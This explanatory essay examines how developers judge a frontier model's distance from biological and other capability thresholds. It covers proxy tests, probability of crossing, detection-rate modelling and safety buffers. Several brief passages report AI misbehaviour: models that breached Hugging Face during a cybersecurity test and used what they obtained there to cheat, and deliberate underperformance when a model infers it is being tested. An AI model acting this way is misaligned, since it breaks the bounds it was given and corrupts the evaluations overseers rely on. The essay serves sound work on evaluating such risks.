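# Estimating how far a frontier AI model is from a capability threshold written in words

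## Capability thresholds written in prose and the judgement they require

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which an AI developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day), each publish a set of thresholds in a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic issued its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The policies cover several dangers, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All three cover biological weapons, and their thresholds for that danger are similar enough to compare almost word by word.

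Reaching a threshold triggers requirements for safeguards or limits on development and release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it must halt further development until it works out what adequate safeguards would be. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, pairs the lower of its two biological thresholds with automatic filters on conversations, access controls for trusted users exempted from those filters, bounties for people who find ways round them, and tighter security. At the higher threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses. It also recommends measures for every developer at that point, such as security that would stop even well-funded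 attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to them on its own. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model at a "critical capability level" normally goes to outside users only after an internal review accepts a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Why capability is the trigger

Developers want to avoid harm, so a policy could in principle name a level of risk, such as a yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, but there is too little evidence to estimate that risk well. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data. It used them to rank scenarios and to get a rough sense of magnitude. OpenAI has no accident statistics to draw on because it tracks only dangers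 that are "net new", meaning outcomes that nobody could bring about at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

Developers can test a model's capabilities before release. Google defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. If a model lacks those abilities, it can't cause harm that way, however many malicious people try. Having them is much weaker evidence that the model adds much risk, because few people may attempt the act, safeguards may hold, or rival models may already offer the same help. Developers therefore use capability to decide when to examine a model closely, and estimate the remaining risk afterwards.

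In practice, capability and risk are no longer clearly separate. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, which weigh capabilities, threats and safeguards together, every three to six months. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the change as less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Google's biological threshold also includes a risk estimate, since a model reaches it when its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so anyone applying the threshold must estimate a quantity that Google itself calls highly uncertain.

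### The biological thresholds side by side

Anthropic has one threshold for existing weapons and another for new ones, which its system cards abbreviate as CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between High and Critical. Google has one critical level, and in April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with | Words that carry no number |
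|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | "significantly help"; "basic technical backgrounds"; "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Designing and deploying a new agent from start to finish without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute"; "scarce human expertise"; "primary barrier" |
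| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with some relevant training | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance"; "basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or no one, if the model runs the equipment itself | A new and highly dangerous threat; or the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new one | Not stated | "highly dangerous"; "comparable to" |
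| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | More expected harm in Google's reference scenarios | A world without generative AI | "uplift"; "severe scale" |

These versions are in force in December 2026, though OpenAI's may not last. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had separate sets of tests for High and for Critical biological capability.

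Some of the wording includes figures. Anthropic's footnotes to the novel-weapons threshold mention a budget in the millions of dollars, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists, and consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures describe the budget, the number of specialists or the scale of the harm, but not how capable the model has to be.

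Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 science graduates complete a demanding laboratory exercise with internet search alone, and 20 in 100 complete it with a model's help. One careful reader of Anthropic's non-novel threshold calls this significant help because the model doubled the success rate. Another replies that 80 in 100 still fail, that the exercise covers only one part of a long process, and that the threshold covers creating *and deploying* a weapon. Both readers accept the data, so a larger trial would narrow the error bars on the success rates without resolving their disagreement.

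They could also disagree about which people the threshold covers. A software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory and a recent microbiology graduate both hold undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, so both fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. A model might help the microbiologist a great deal and the engineer hardly at all. OpenAI's wording adds the word "relevant", which probably excludes the engineer. It is also more demanding, because the assistance must "enable" novices to create the threat. Saving six months for someone who would have succeeded anyway is significant help, but it arguably doesn't enable them to create the threat.

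The baseline matters as much as the verb. *Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated alternative, the baseline. OpenAI's baseline for High is the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Advice that any chatbot now gives still counts as uplift against either baseline. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best models of 2023, so help that those models could already give doesn't count. Anthropic names no baseline for non-novel weapons, and an evaluator who compares the model with today's internet will find less uplift than one who compares it with the internet of five years ago.

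Readers can also disagree about what "functionally substitute" means. Anthropic explains that, with the model, a well-resourced team could do the end-to-end work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the rare specialists. One reader may take this to mean that the model can answer whatever the team would have asked the specialist. Another may think most of a specialist's value lies in noticing, unasked, that an experiment is going wrong, so a model that only answers questions does only part of the specialist's job. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the threat it had in mind more closely, so earlier estimates of a model's distance refer to a slightly different threshold.

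The same problem arises outside biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". OpenAI wrote of a model "automating" attacks, but the commentary points out that AI might boost human attackers enormously before it automates anything. On a literal reading, such a model would stay below the threshold.

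### What evaluators can observe

The decisive experiment would be to ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help. No responsible evaluator can run it, so evaluators use *proxy tasks*, which are safe, gradable exercises that stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, with questions on matters such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a more elaborate case, in which the testing company Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design checks on its own results. Evaluators must still judge how much a good score on harmless organisms in a simulation implies about dangerous ones in a real laboratory.

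A low score is ambiguous too, because a model can fail for reasons that would not stop a determined user. It may refuse the request, lack the right tools, or run on settings that limit how long it reasons. *Capability elicitation* means removing such obstacles during testing so that the score reflects the model's full ability. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and even then regards the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. SecureBio, an outside tester, received several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards in the model or around it (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Elicitation is not always this thorough. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques,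 such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated the models was low.

### Rule-out and rule-in evidence

*Rule-out evidence* shows that a model is below a threshold, and *rule-in evidence* shows that the model has reached it. There can be neither kind of evidence for a model, and much confusion about safety announcements comes from assuming that when one kind is lost, the other has been found.

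If a model fails under strong elicitation at a skill that every plausible route to the threshold requires, it is below the threshold, and the evaluator can stop there. If it passes, the evaluator loses one reason for confidence that it is below the threshold but learns little else, because the person using the model would still need many other things to go right. Ruling the model in takes evidence about the whole task, such as evidence that people with the stated background succeed at something close to it with the model and fail without it. Cheap tests of single skills are therefore good for ruling out weak models but stop being useful once models pass them. Evidence for ruling a model in is slow and expensive to gather, so a model can go a long time without being ruled in or out.

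OpenAI's model Astra went through this sequence in cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. In early August, OpenAI announced that it lacked the evidence to rule out Critical capability, which for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold and attributed the change in assessment to further evidence and additional evaluations.

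Developers have made different choices about the burden of proof in this interval. In 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" of that capability. In February 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that less would depend on that determination. Google has written the burden of proof into one of its definitions, so that missing evidence is enough for a model to reach the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when, absent further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model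 would significantly undermine human control.

### What a judgement of distance is for

Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped them and required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It made the change because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be triggered well before the real level of concern, and because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Under the new approach, two companies can apply the same written threshold and reach different conclusions. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. OpenAI kept scores fixed in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but these scores do not settle its determination, which also draws on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

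The judgement determines how much more testing a model gets. When OpenAI's automated tests leave doubt, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to misuse the model or studies in a real laboratory. A model that seems far from every threshold does not need one. Google may evaluate its models more often if progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer, the gap it deliberately leaves between the capability level that triggers action and the level it considers dangerous.

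Developers also use a model's estimated distance from a threshold to decide when to start preparing safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so OpenAI commits to start work on them once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff and sometimes outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they find that it substantively "remains distant" and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. The same estimate can therefore lead to either new safeguards or a new alert threshold, even though there is no agreed unit for measuring distance.

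Release is the decision with the most at stake. Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable to deploy, so an error in estimating distance directly affects the public. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether the company believes a model has crossed a threshold, but the current policy does not require them to state how far a model is from a threshold it has not crossed. Erring on the side of caution can also use up computing power and delay training. In August 2026, after the finding about Astra and a separate incident in which another unreleased model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold.

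## What the distance can be measured in

Suppose an evaluator reports five findings about a model. The model scores 60 on a test with a cut-off score of 70, which the evaluator treats as equivalent to the threshold. A successor with three times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would probably score 70. At the present pace, the developer will reach that scale in six months. A novice using the current model still can't complete two of the five steps that lead to a weapon. The evaluator estimates a 10% chance that the model has already crossed the threshold.

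"Far from the threshold" has no meaning until someone chooses a unit. Two readers who agree on every fact about this model can still disagree about the distance, because one thinks six months is a short time to build safeguards and calls the model close, while the other thinks two missing steps are enough to stop a novice and calls it far. Each of these five units needs different evidence and leaves something different out.

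### Five units

Distance is easiest to compute in test points, as the cut-off score minus the model's score, but the cut-off is hard to defend. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers turn each threshold into a test score and acknowledges that this is hard. An early OpenAI experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation*, illustrates the difficulty. Access to a language model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and that of students' answers by 0.25, compared with internet access alone. Neither gain was statistically significant. Even a statistically significant gain would have been hard to use, because OpenAI did not know how large a gain would meaningfully increase risk, so a quarter of a point might be a small fraction of the distance to the threshold or all of it.

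Points also represent different amounts of progress. The last ten points on a test may take far more progress than the ten before them. Once models saturate the test, scoring so high that it no longer separates them, the distance in points stays the same while ability keeps growing. An evaluator also cannot add up points from different tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures a model's hazardous knowledge in logits (a scale on which each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7), its resistance to misuse in rubric points, and its refusals as a proportion. These have no meaningful sum, so the framework compares models one measure at a time.

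Effective compute avoids some of this trouble because it is a single scale for all models. Distances on this scale are ratios. In Anthropic's example, a developer that triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year has a ninefold "effective scaleup". Developers can measure and forecast raw compute early, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, though the paper calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk. To turn effective compute into a distance from a threshold, an evaluator also needs a curve that relates it to performance on the dangerous task, and may have to build that curve by testing smaller models.

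Effective compute leaves out any gain that comes after training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

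Anyone planning safeguards wants the distance in calendar time. Estimating it requires everything the compute estimate requires, plus an assumed pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a threefold gap closes in six months. If progress doubles in Anthropic's sense, to 81-fold a year, the same gap closes in three months, even though the tested model has not changed. Strictly, a date describes the developer's future models, since a finished model gets closer to the threshold only when people find better ways to use it.

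The fourth unit is the number of steps that a particular actor still can't complete. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the actor's expertise and resources as a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible as a gate. A novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state each start with different rungs in place, and the model adds more, so the same model leaves them at different distances from the gate. An explanation of uranium enrichment may help a state that owns centrifuges but does little for a person without them. To count steps, the evaluator needs a list of them and an inventory of what the actor already has. Counting also treats the steps as equal, though one may take a week of reading and another years of laboratory practice.

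Probability is the only one of the five measures that directly expresses the evaluator's doubt. It allows comparisons between dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it can inform a decision about whether a delay is worthwhile. However, it combines uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about the threshold. An evaluator may report 10% for a poorly tested model and a clear threshold, in which case more testing would help, or for a thoroughly tested model and a threshold that nobody can locate.

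### One threshold, six variables

A threshold written in prose combines several quantities, whichever unit the evaluator chooses. OpenAI's High threshold for biology contains at least six, and its wording specifies only some of them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had to specify all six before they could run a study for Amazon, which has its own safety framework. Their choices for biology show one way to specify these quantities.

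| Variable | OpenAI's High threshold | Gupta and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | At least one college course in a relevant life science, but no completed degree in the field |
| Baseline tools | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The internet, through a traditional search engine |
| Task | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Writing a plan, which nobody carries out, for an attack with at least 100 casualties |
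| Size of improvement | "Meaningful" | Statistically significant, and at least 10% of the rating scale |
| Reliability | No figure; the help "enables" the actor | Experts' estimates of success exceed a level based on historical attempts |
| Cost | No figure | A fixed budget of $7,500 |

More than 500 non-experts took part, in separate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned with an unreleased model and some with search alone, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The study had set the bar at 10%, so the model cleared it everywhere. On the size of the improvement, it cleared the bar only for radiological weapons. In chemistry,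 then, the model was well past the line for the quality of its teaching and short of the line for what people gained from it. (Amazon later retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and in a retest it no longer exceeded the study's criteria.)

To get a single distance from such a profile, an evaluator needs a rule for combining the variables, and the rule can affect the result more than the data do. Gupta and colleagues required a model to exceed all of their capability criteria, which it did in one of four domains. If they had required it to exceed at least one criterion instead, the same ratings would have put the model over the threshold in all four.

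They also chose to define a sufficient improvement as an increase of 10% of the scale, which on a scale from 0 to 100% means ten percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% therefore counts, but a rise from 1% to 9% does not, even though it makes success nine times as likely. For biological plans written with the model, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%. By that estimate, the model could not have produced a ten-point improvement even if plans written without it had scored zero. When success is rare, a rule based on percentage points can miss an alarming relative increase.

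Another way to combine variables is to multiply them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages and multiplies the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In a shorter chain of three stages, with invented chances of 50%, 10% and 10%, an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. A model that makes the first stage certain doubles this to 1%, but 99 attempts in 100 still fail. The paper draws the same lesson about real models, whose largest measured gains are in information and planning, while the physical and hands-on stages still hold most attackers back.

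They also warn against relying too heavily on this arithmetic for reassurance. An attacker who fails to obtain materials one way may try another. If a stage offers two independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance of getting through is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so an evaluator who treats the stage as a single 10% chance understates the danger. And if the chances at several stages rise together, for instance through laboratory automation, their product grows much faster than any one of them.

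Averaging the six variables would be a poor rule, because excellent explanations could then make up for missing materials. The most cautious practice is to report all the variables separately, as *FUSE* does with its three measures. But a developer must eventually decide whether the safeguards apply, and that decision combines the variables even if nobody writes the rule down. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" instead of a written rule, so two of its advisers could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the distance.

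### A probability with two sources of doubt

Suppose the evaluator has settled on a rule and can place both the model and the threshold on one scale. Let A be the model's ability and T the level at which the threshold lies. The estimate of A contains error because tests sample a limited number of tasks. T is uncertain too, because careful readers place the same words at different levels, though a panel of experts might narrow the range. If both errors are normal (bell-shaped) and independent, the difference between A and T is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is then

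P(A > T) = Φ( (a − t) / √(s² + u²) )

where a and t are the best estimates of A and T, s and u are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With invented numbers, let a be 1.2 with an error of 0.3, and let t be 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The model is then an estimated 0.8 below the threshold. The combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.58, so the gap is 1.37 standard deviations and the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is about 8.5%. Now suppose a second group of readers interprets the wording quite differently, so the evaluator raises the uncertainty in T to 1.0. The probability rises to about 22%, even though the test scores have not changed.

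Removing all test error would lower the 8.5% only to 5.5%, and the 22% to 21%. If everyone agreed that the threshold was exactly 2.0, the probability would be just 0.4%, even with the original test error. Vague wording can therefore matter more than noisy tests. When it does, a developer would learn more from spending an afternoon defining "meaningful" than from adding a thousand test questions.

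Vagueness pulls every estimated probability of a crossing towards 50%, which makes it harder to conclude either that a model has crossed the threshold or that it has not. It can therefore make a model look less dangerous: for a model with a best estimate of 2.8, the same change in T lowers the probability from about 91% to 78%.

Something close to this happened in April 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that its threshold for novel weapons, taken "at face value", would cover "many models already". The company rejected this reading as too literal to match the risk it had in mind, and judged that the model was below the threshold. So A was above T on the literal reading and below it on Anthropic's, and no test could have shown which reading was right. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in May.

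The uncertainty in T is partly about wording and partly factual, since nobody knows exactly how much help would let a novice succeed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A developer can remove the uncertainty about wording by deciding what the words mean, but reducing the factual uncertainty takes research. To the extent that u reflects wording, the 8.5% is more the share of reasonable readings under which the model has already crossed the threshold than the probability that some unknown fact is true.

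Most statistical work on these questions deals with the error in A. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask how many failed attempts justify the conclusion that a model succeeds less often than some tolerated rate. For a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, it takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. They found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were statistically too weak to support the policy claims that accompanied them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that below a certain rate, no feasible number of attempts makes a result with no successes informative. Both analyses start from a stated rate, which thresholds written in words rarely include.

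The formula assumes that errors in the tests are unrelated to errors in interpreting the threshold. They may be related if the same specialists do both, and in the first example a correlation of 0.5 would change the 8.5% to about 3% or 13%, depending on its sign. The formula also assumes that test errors are as likely to be too high as too low, which is more doubtful because tests more often understate what a model can do. If they understated it by 0.4 in the example, the true centre of A would be 1.6 and the probability of a crossing would be about 25%.

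### Why tests tend to run behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a theoretical model of this tendency in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They assume that all dangers lie on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. At each level y, the evaluator's tests have a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect an AI model that can reach that level. The AI model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects the capability.

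The lower bound follows at once. The estimate can't be higher than the truth, because no test up there ever succeeds, and it is lower whenever the tests just beneath the true level miss. For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, every test between ŷ and the true level yₜ must miss. The probability of that is

F(ŷ) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(yₜ − ŷ)), and the average shortfall soon settles at 1/k. A sensitivity of 2 leaves the estimate half a level too low on average, and a sensitivity of 0.5 leaves it two levels too low. A safety buffer has to cover at least this shortfall. Bova and colleagues define bias as the average estimate minus the truth. The bias is therefore negative here, although they describe it as positive.

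Delay arises in the same way. If the threshold is at level 5 and capability rises by one level per period, the evaluator notices that a model has passed 5 only once some test above 5 detects it. This takes an average of half a period with a sensitivity of 2 and about 1.5 periods with a sensitivity of 0.5. At the lower sensitivity, there is just under a 10% chance that the evaluator still hasn't noticed when models reach the top of the scale.

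The result changes sharply if the harder tests are missing. If the evaluator runs out of money and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set of tests has a exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 40%, chance of missing the crossing altogether. The average delay falls to 1.27 periods because it covers only the crossings that the evaluator detected, which leaves out the slowest cases. When Bova and colleagues instead placed the threshold beyond the point where testing thins out, the chance of a miss rose above 80% even for the stronger set.

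Bova and colleagues also use the model to recommend splitting a limited testing budget between tests around the current best estimate of capability and tests at the threshold. If evaluators test only around the estimate, they will place each new batch of tests too low, because the estimate is already too low, and the errors will accumulate. Testing only at the threshold will not show them capability approaching it, and they may cut the budget, believing the danger is remote.

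How well these results apply outside the model depends on its assumptions, the least realistic of which is the single scale. In the Amazon study, the chemical and radiological plans got almost the same ratings for expert-level instruction, but only the radiological plans showed a sufficient improvement. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on a virology test (roughly 42% against 38%) but was slightly less helpful to people in a trial. The trial was small, and the reversal may be noise. Still, these results don't show which model would rank higher on a single scale of danger.

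Tests can also give false alarms. CSIS recounts that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test, and that the information they obtained there helped them cheat. An evaluator who looked only at the final score would have credited them with solving tasks they had not solved. The evaluator would still have been right to worry, because the break-in was itself strong evidence of dangerous ability. If a model had simply memorised the answers, there would be no such evidence behind the false alarm, and the estimate would no longer be a lower bound.

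The formula also assumes that misses are independent, so that failure on the harder tests gives no information about whether the easier ones will also miss. If one cause, such as a missing software tool, makes many tests fail together, extra tests add much less than the formula implies. Deliberate underperformance is the worst case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits the total information available from any combination of tests. The true shortfall could then be far larger than 1/k.

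Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They could not work out the sensitivities from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier models. To measure r(y) directly, an evaluator would need models already known to have the capability, and would then count how often the tests found it. The GPT-4 Turbo result comes close to such a measurement, because a second team with better tools later succeeded and showed what the first test had missed. Until someone makes a similar attempt on a new model, the evaluator has to guess how far the model's score lies below its ability.

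## How safety buffers are sized

A developer that cannot precisely measure a model's distance from a threshold can leave a margin for error. It tests for a lower level of capability and acts once a model reaches that level. The gap between the lower level and the threshold is the safety buffer. To size it, the developer estimates how far a model could advance before the next test and how much the last test could have missed. Both are somewhat easier to estimate than the model's exact position. A buffer does not fix vague wording, though, because it is measured from wherever the reader places the threshold.

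### Anthropic's 6-fold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical buffer in effective compute. This quantity cannot be measured directly, so Anthropic planned to infer it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Anthropic worried that a model could pass a danger level between tests, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious test takes time and often some fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). It promised to test after every 4-fold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also designed the tests to trigger below the level that concerned it, aiming for a 6-fold gap in effective compute.

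If the level of concern is 6 units, a 6-fold buffer makes the tests trigger at 1 unit. A model tested at 0.99 units does not trigger them. The next test is due after a 4-fold rise, at just under 4 units, and the model triggers it. Training can then continue by a further factor of about 1.5 before the model reaches 6 units, and the testers have until then to finish. The buffer is the product of the two factors, 4 × 1.5 = 6. Anthropic published only the 4 and the 6, explaining that the larger figure would let training continue safely during tests. The 1.5 is inferred from those two figures.

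Anthropic also planned for the possibility that its buffer was the wrong size. If a model triggered the tests, the company would study it more closely and pause training unless the security measures for the next level were already in place. If the tests proved too cautious, with a buffer wider than 6-fold, the company would write new ones. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

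### What else the gap has to cover

Growth between tests and during tests uses up the whole 6-fold gap. That leaves no margin for ability the testers missed, improvements people make after release, or measurement error. Effective compute is measured in ratios, so allowances for these have to be multiplied together.

A safety buffer can be too small if testers miss some of a model's ability. With a 6-fold buffer, tests meant to trigger at a level of 1 sit below a level of concern of 6. If testers draw out only half of what a model can do, the tests trigger at a true level of 2 instead. A model just under 2 does not trigger them, and with a 4-fold interval between tests, it reaches nearly 8 by the next one. With this buffer and interval, any shortfall greater than 1.5-fold can let a model cross the threshold between tests.

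Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could set a true upper bound on what a model can do. It tried to limit how far its tests underestimated a model by using close to its best techniques and making sure that refusals did not hide an ability. It also built part of the safety buffer into the threshold. A model counted as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing immediately, or after extra work that used the best techniques then known and cost less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would mean less than $1 million of further tuning and tool-building.

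That clause does not cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, so Anthropic chose to retest every three months. If it found that a released model had the ability after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers. It expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

A released model's actual buffer would depend on when its training ended. A model that finished at 3.9 times the compute level of the last model tested did not yet need another test based on compute. If that last model had been just under the trigger, a factor of only about 1.5 remained (6 / 3.9 = 1.54) to cover both ability the tests had missed and all improvements before the next quarterly test.

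Measurement error is easiest to see in Anthropic's draft test of autonomy, which had five sample tasks, each meant to take an expert 2–8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the test if it passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks has a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and failing to trigger the test. With 20 tasks, the chance of failing to trigger it falls to 13%. Requiring only one success in ten tries makes the test easier to trigger, because a model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a task still has a 65% chance of passing it. Anthropic chose this rule because it expected that someone could easily raise such a success rate much higher. The scoring therefore included a small buffer, though its size in compute is unknown.

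These allowances multiply. With invented factors of 2 for missed ability and 2.5 for later improvements, the buffer becomes 4 × 1.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 30-fold. This uses only best guesses and leaves no room for error. Suppose typical errors are 1.5-fold for missed ability, 2-fold for later improvements and 1.5-fold for measurement. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a developer that wants 95% confidence needs a further factor of about 4.4, for a total of roughly 130-fold. At ninefold growth a year, this is more than two years of progress. A developer with such a buffer would put its strongest safeguards on models that were probably years from the threshold, and those safeguards would hinder legitimate users.

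A developer who adds an allowance for abilities that testers missed to an allowance for later improvements may count some gains twice. If testers overlook a prompting trick in March and a user discovers it in June, the gain from that trick fits both allowances, but the developer should count it only once.

### How much improvements after training add

A factor of 1.5 looks small next to GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on the buffer-overflow test, which came from better software. To compare that gain with a buffer, an evaluator has to convert it into effective compute, using a curve that relates effective compute to the success rate. In a simple version, the odds of success are proportional to C^k, where C is effective compute and k is the steepness of the curve.

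The new software multiplied the odds of success by about 47 (from 0.05/0.95 to 0.71/0.29). To get the same gain by training alone, a developer would need 47 times as much effective compute if k is 1, or 3.6 times as much if k is 3. For a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute to be enough, k would have to be above 9, and doubling effective compute would then take a model from 5% success to about 97%.

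This is one striking case, and the first attempt was weak, so it is better evidence of how much a test can miss than of how much a year of tinkering typically adds. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy counted post-training improvements by elapsed time because, the company explained, it lacked a metric to estimate their effect more precisely. In 2023, it had suggested that the pace of such improvements might call for a more conservative buffer at higher levels of risk, but it did not propose a size.

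### Whether effective compute tracks dangerous skills

The steepness of the curve, k, also matters when a developer turns a buffer into a cut-off score. If the threshold corresponds to 50% success on some dangerous task, a model 6-fold below it succeeds 14% of the time when k is 1 and about 0.5% of the time when k is 3. A model that scores 5% is 19-fold below the threshold when k is 1 but only 2.7-fold below it when k is 3, so an evaluator who does not know k cannot tell whether that model is inside the buffer. Anthropic set the cut-off for its autonomy test at half of the tasks to create the buffer, but its policy did not include a curve relating that score to a 6-fold gap.

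A single k may not fit every skill. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, a K-fold rise in effective compute is an improvement in performance equal to what K times the training compute would have brought. The company planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Suppose the mix covers two skills, weighted equally on a logarithmic scale. If coding improves by the equivalent of 2-fold and virology by the equivalent of 8-fold, the index rises 4-fold (√(2 × 8) = 4), which triggers a test. By then, virology has already exceeded a 6-fold buffer.

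The 2025 definition also covered only pretrained models, which have finished the first stage of training, on a large body of general data. Later training could add a dangerous skill without changing the index, so the policy also needed a trigger based on elapsed time.

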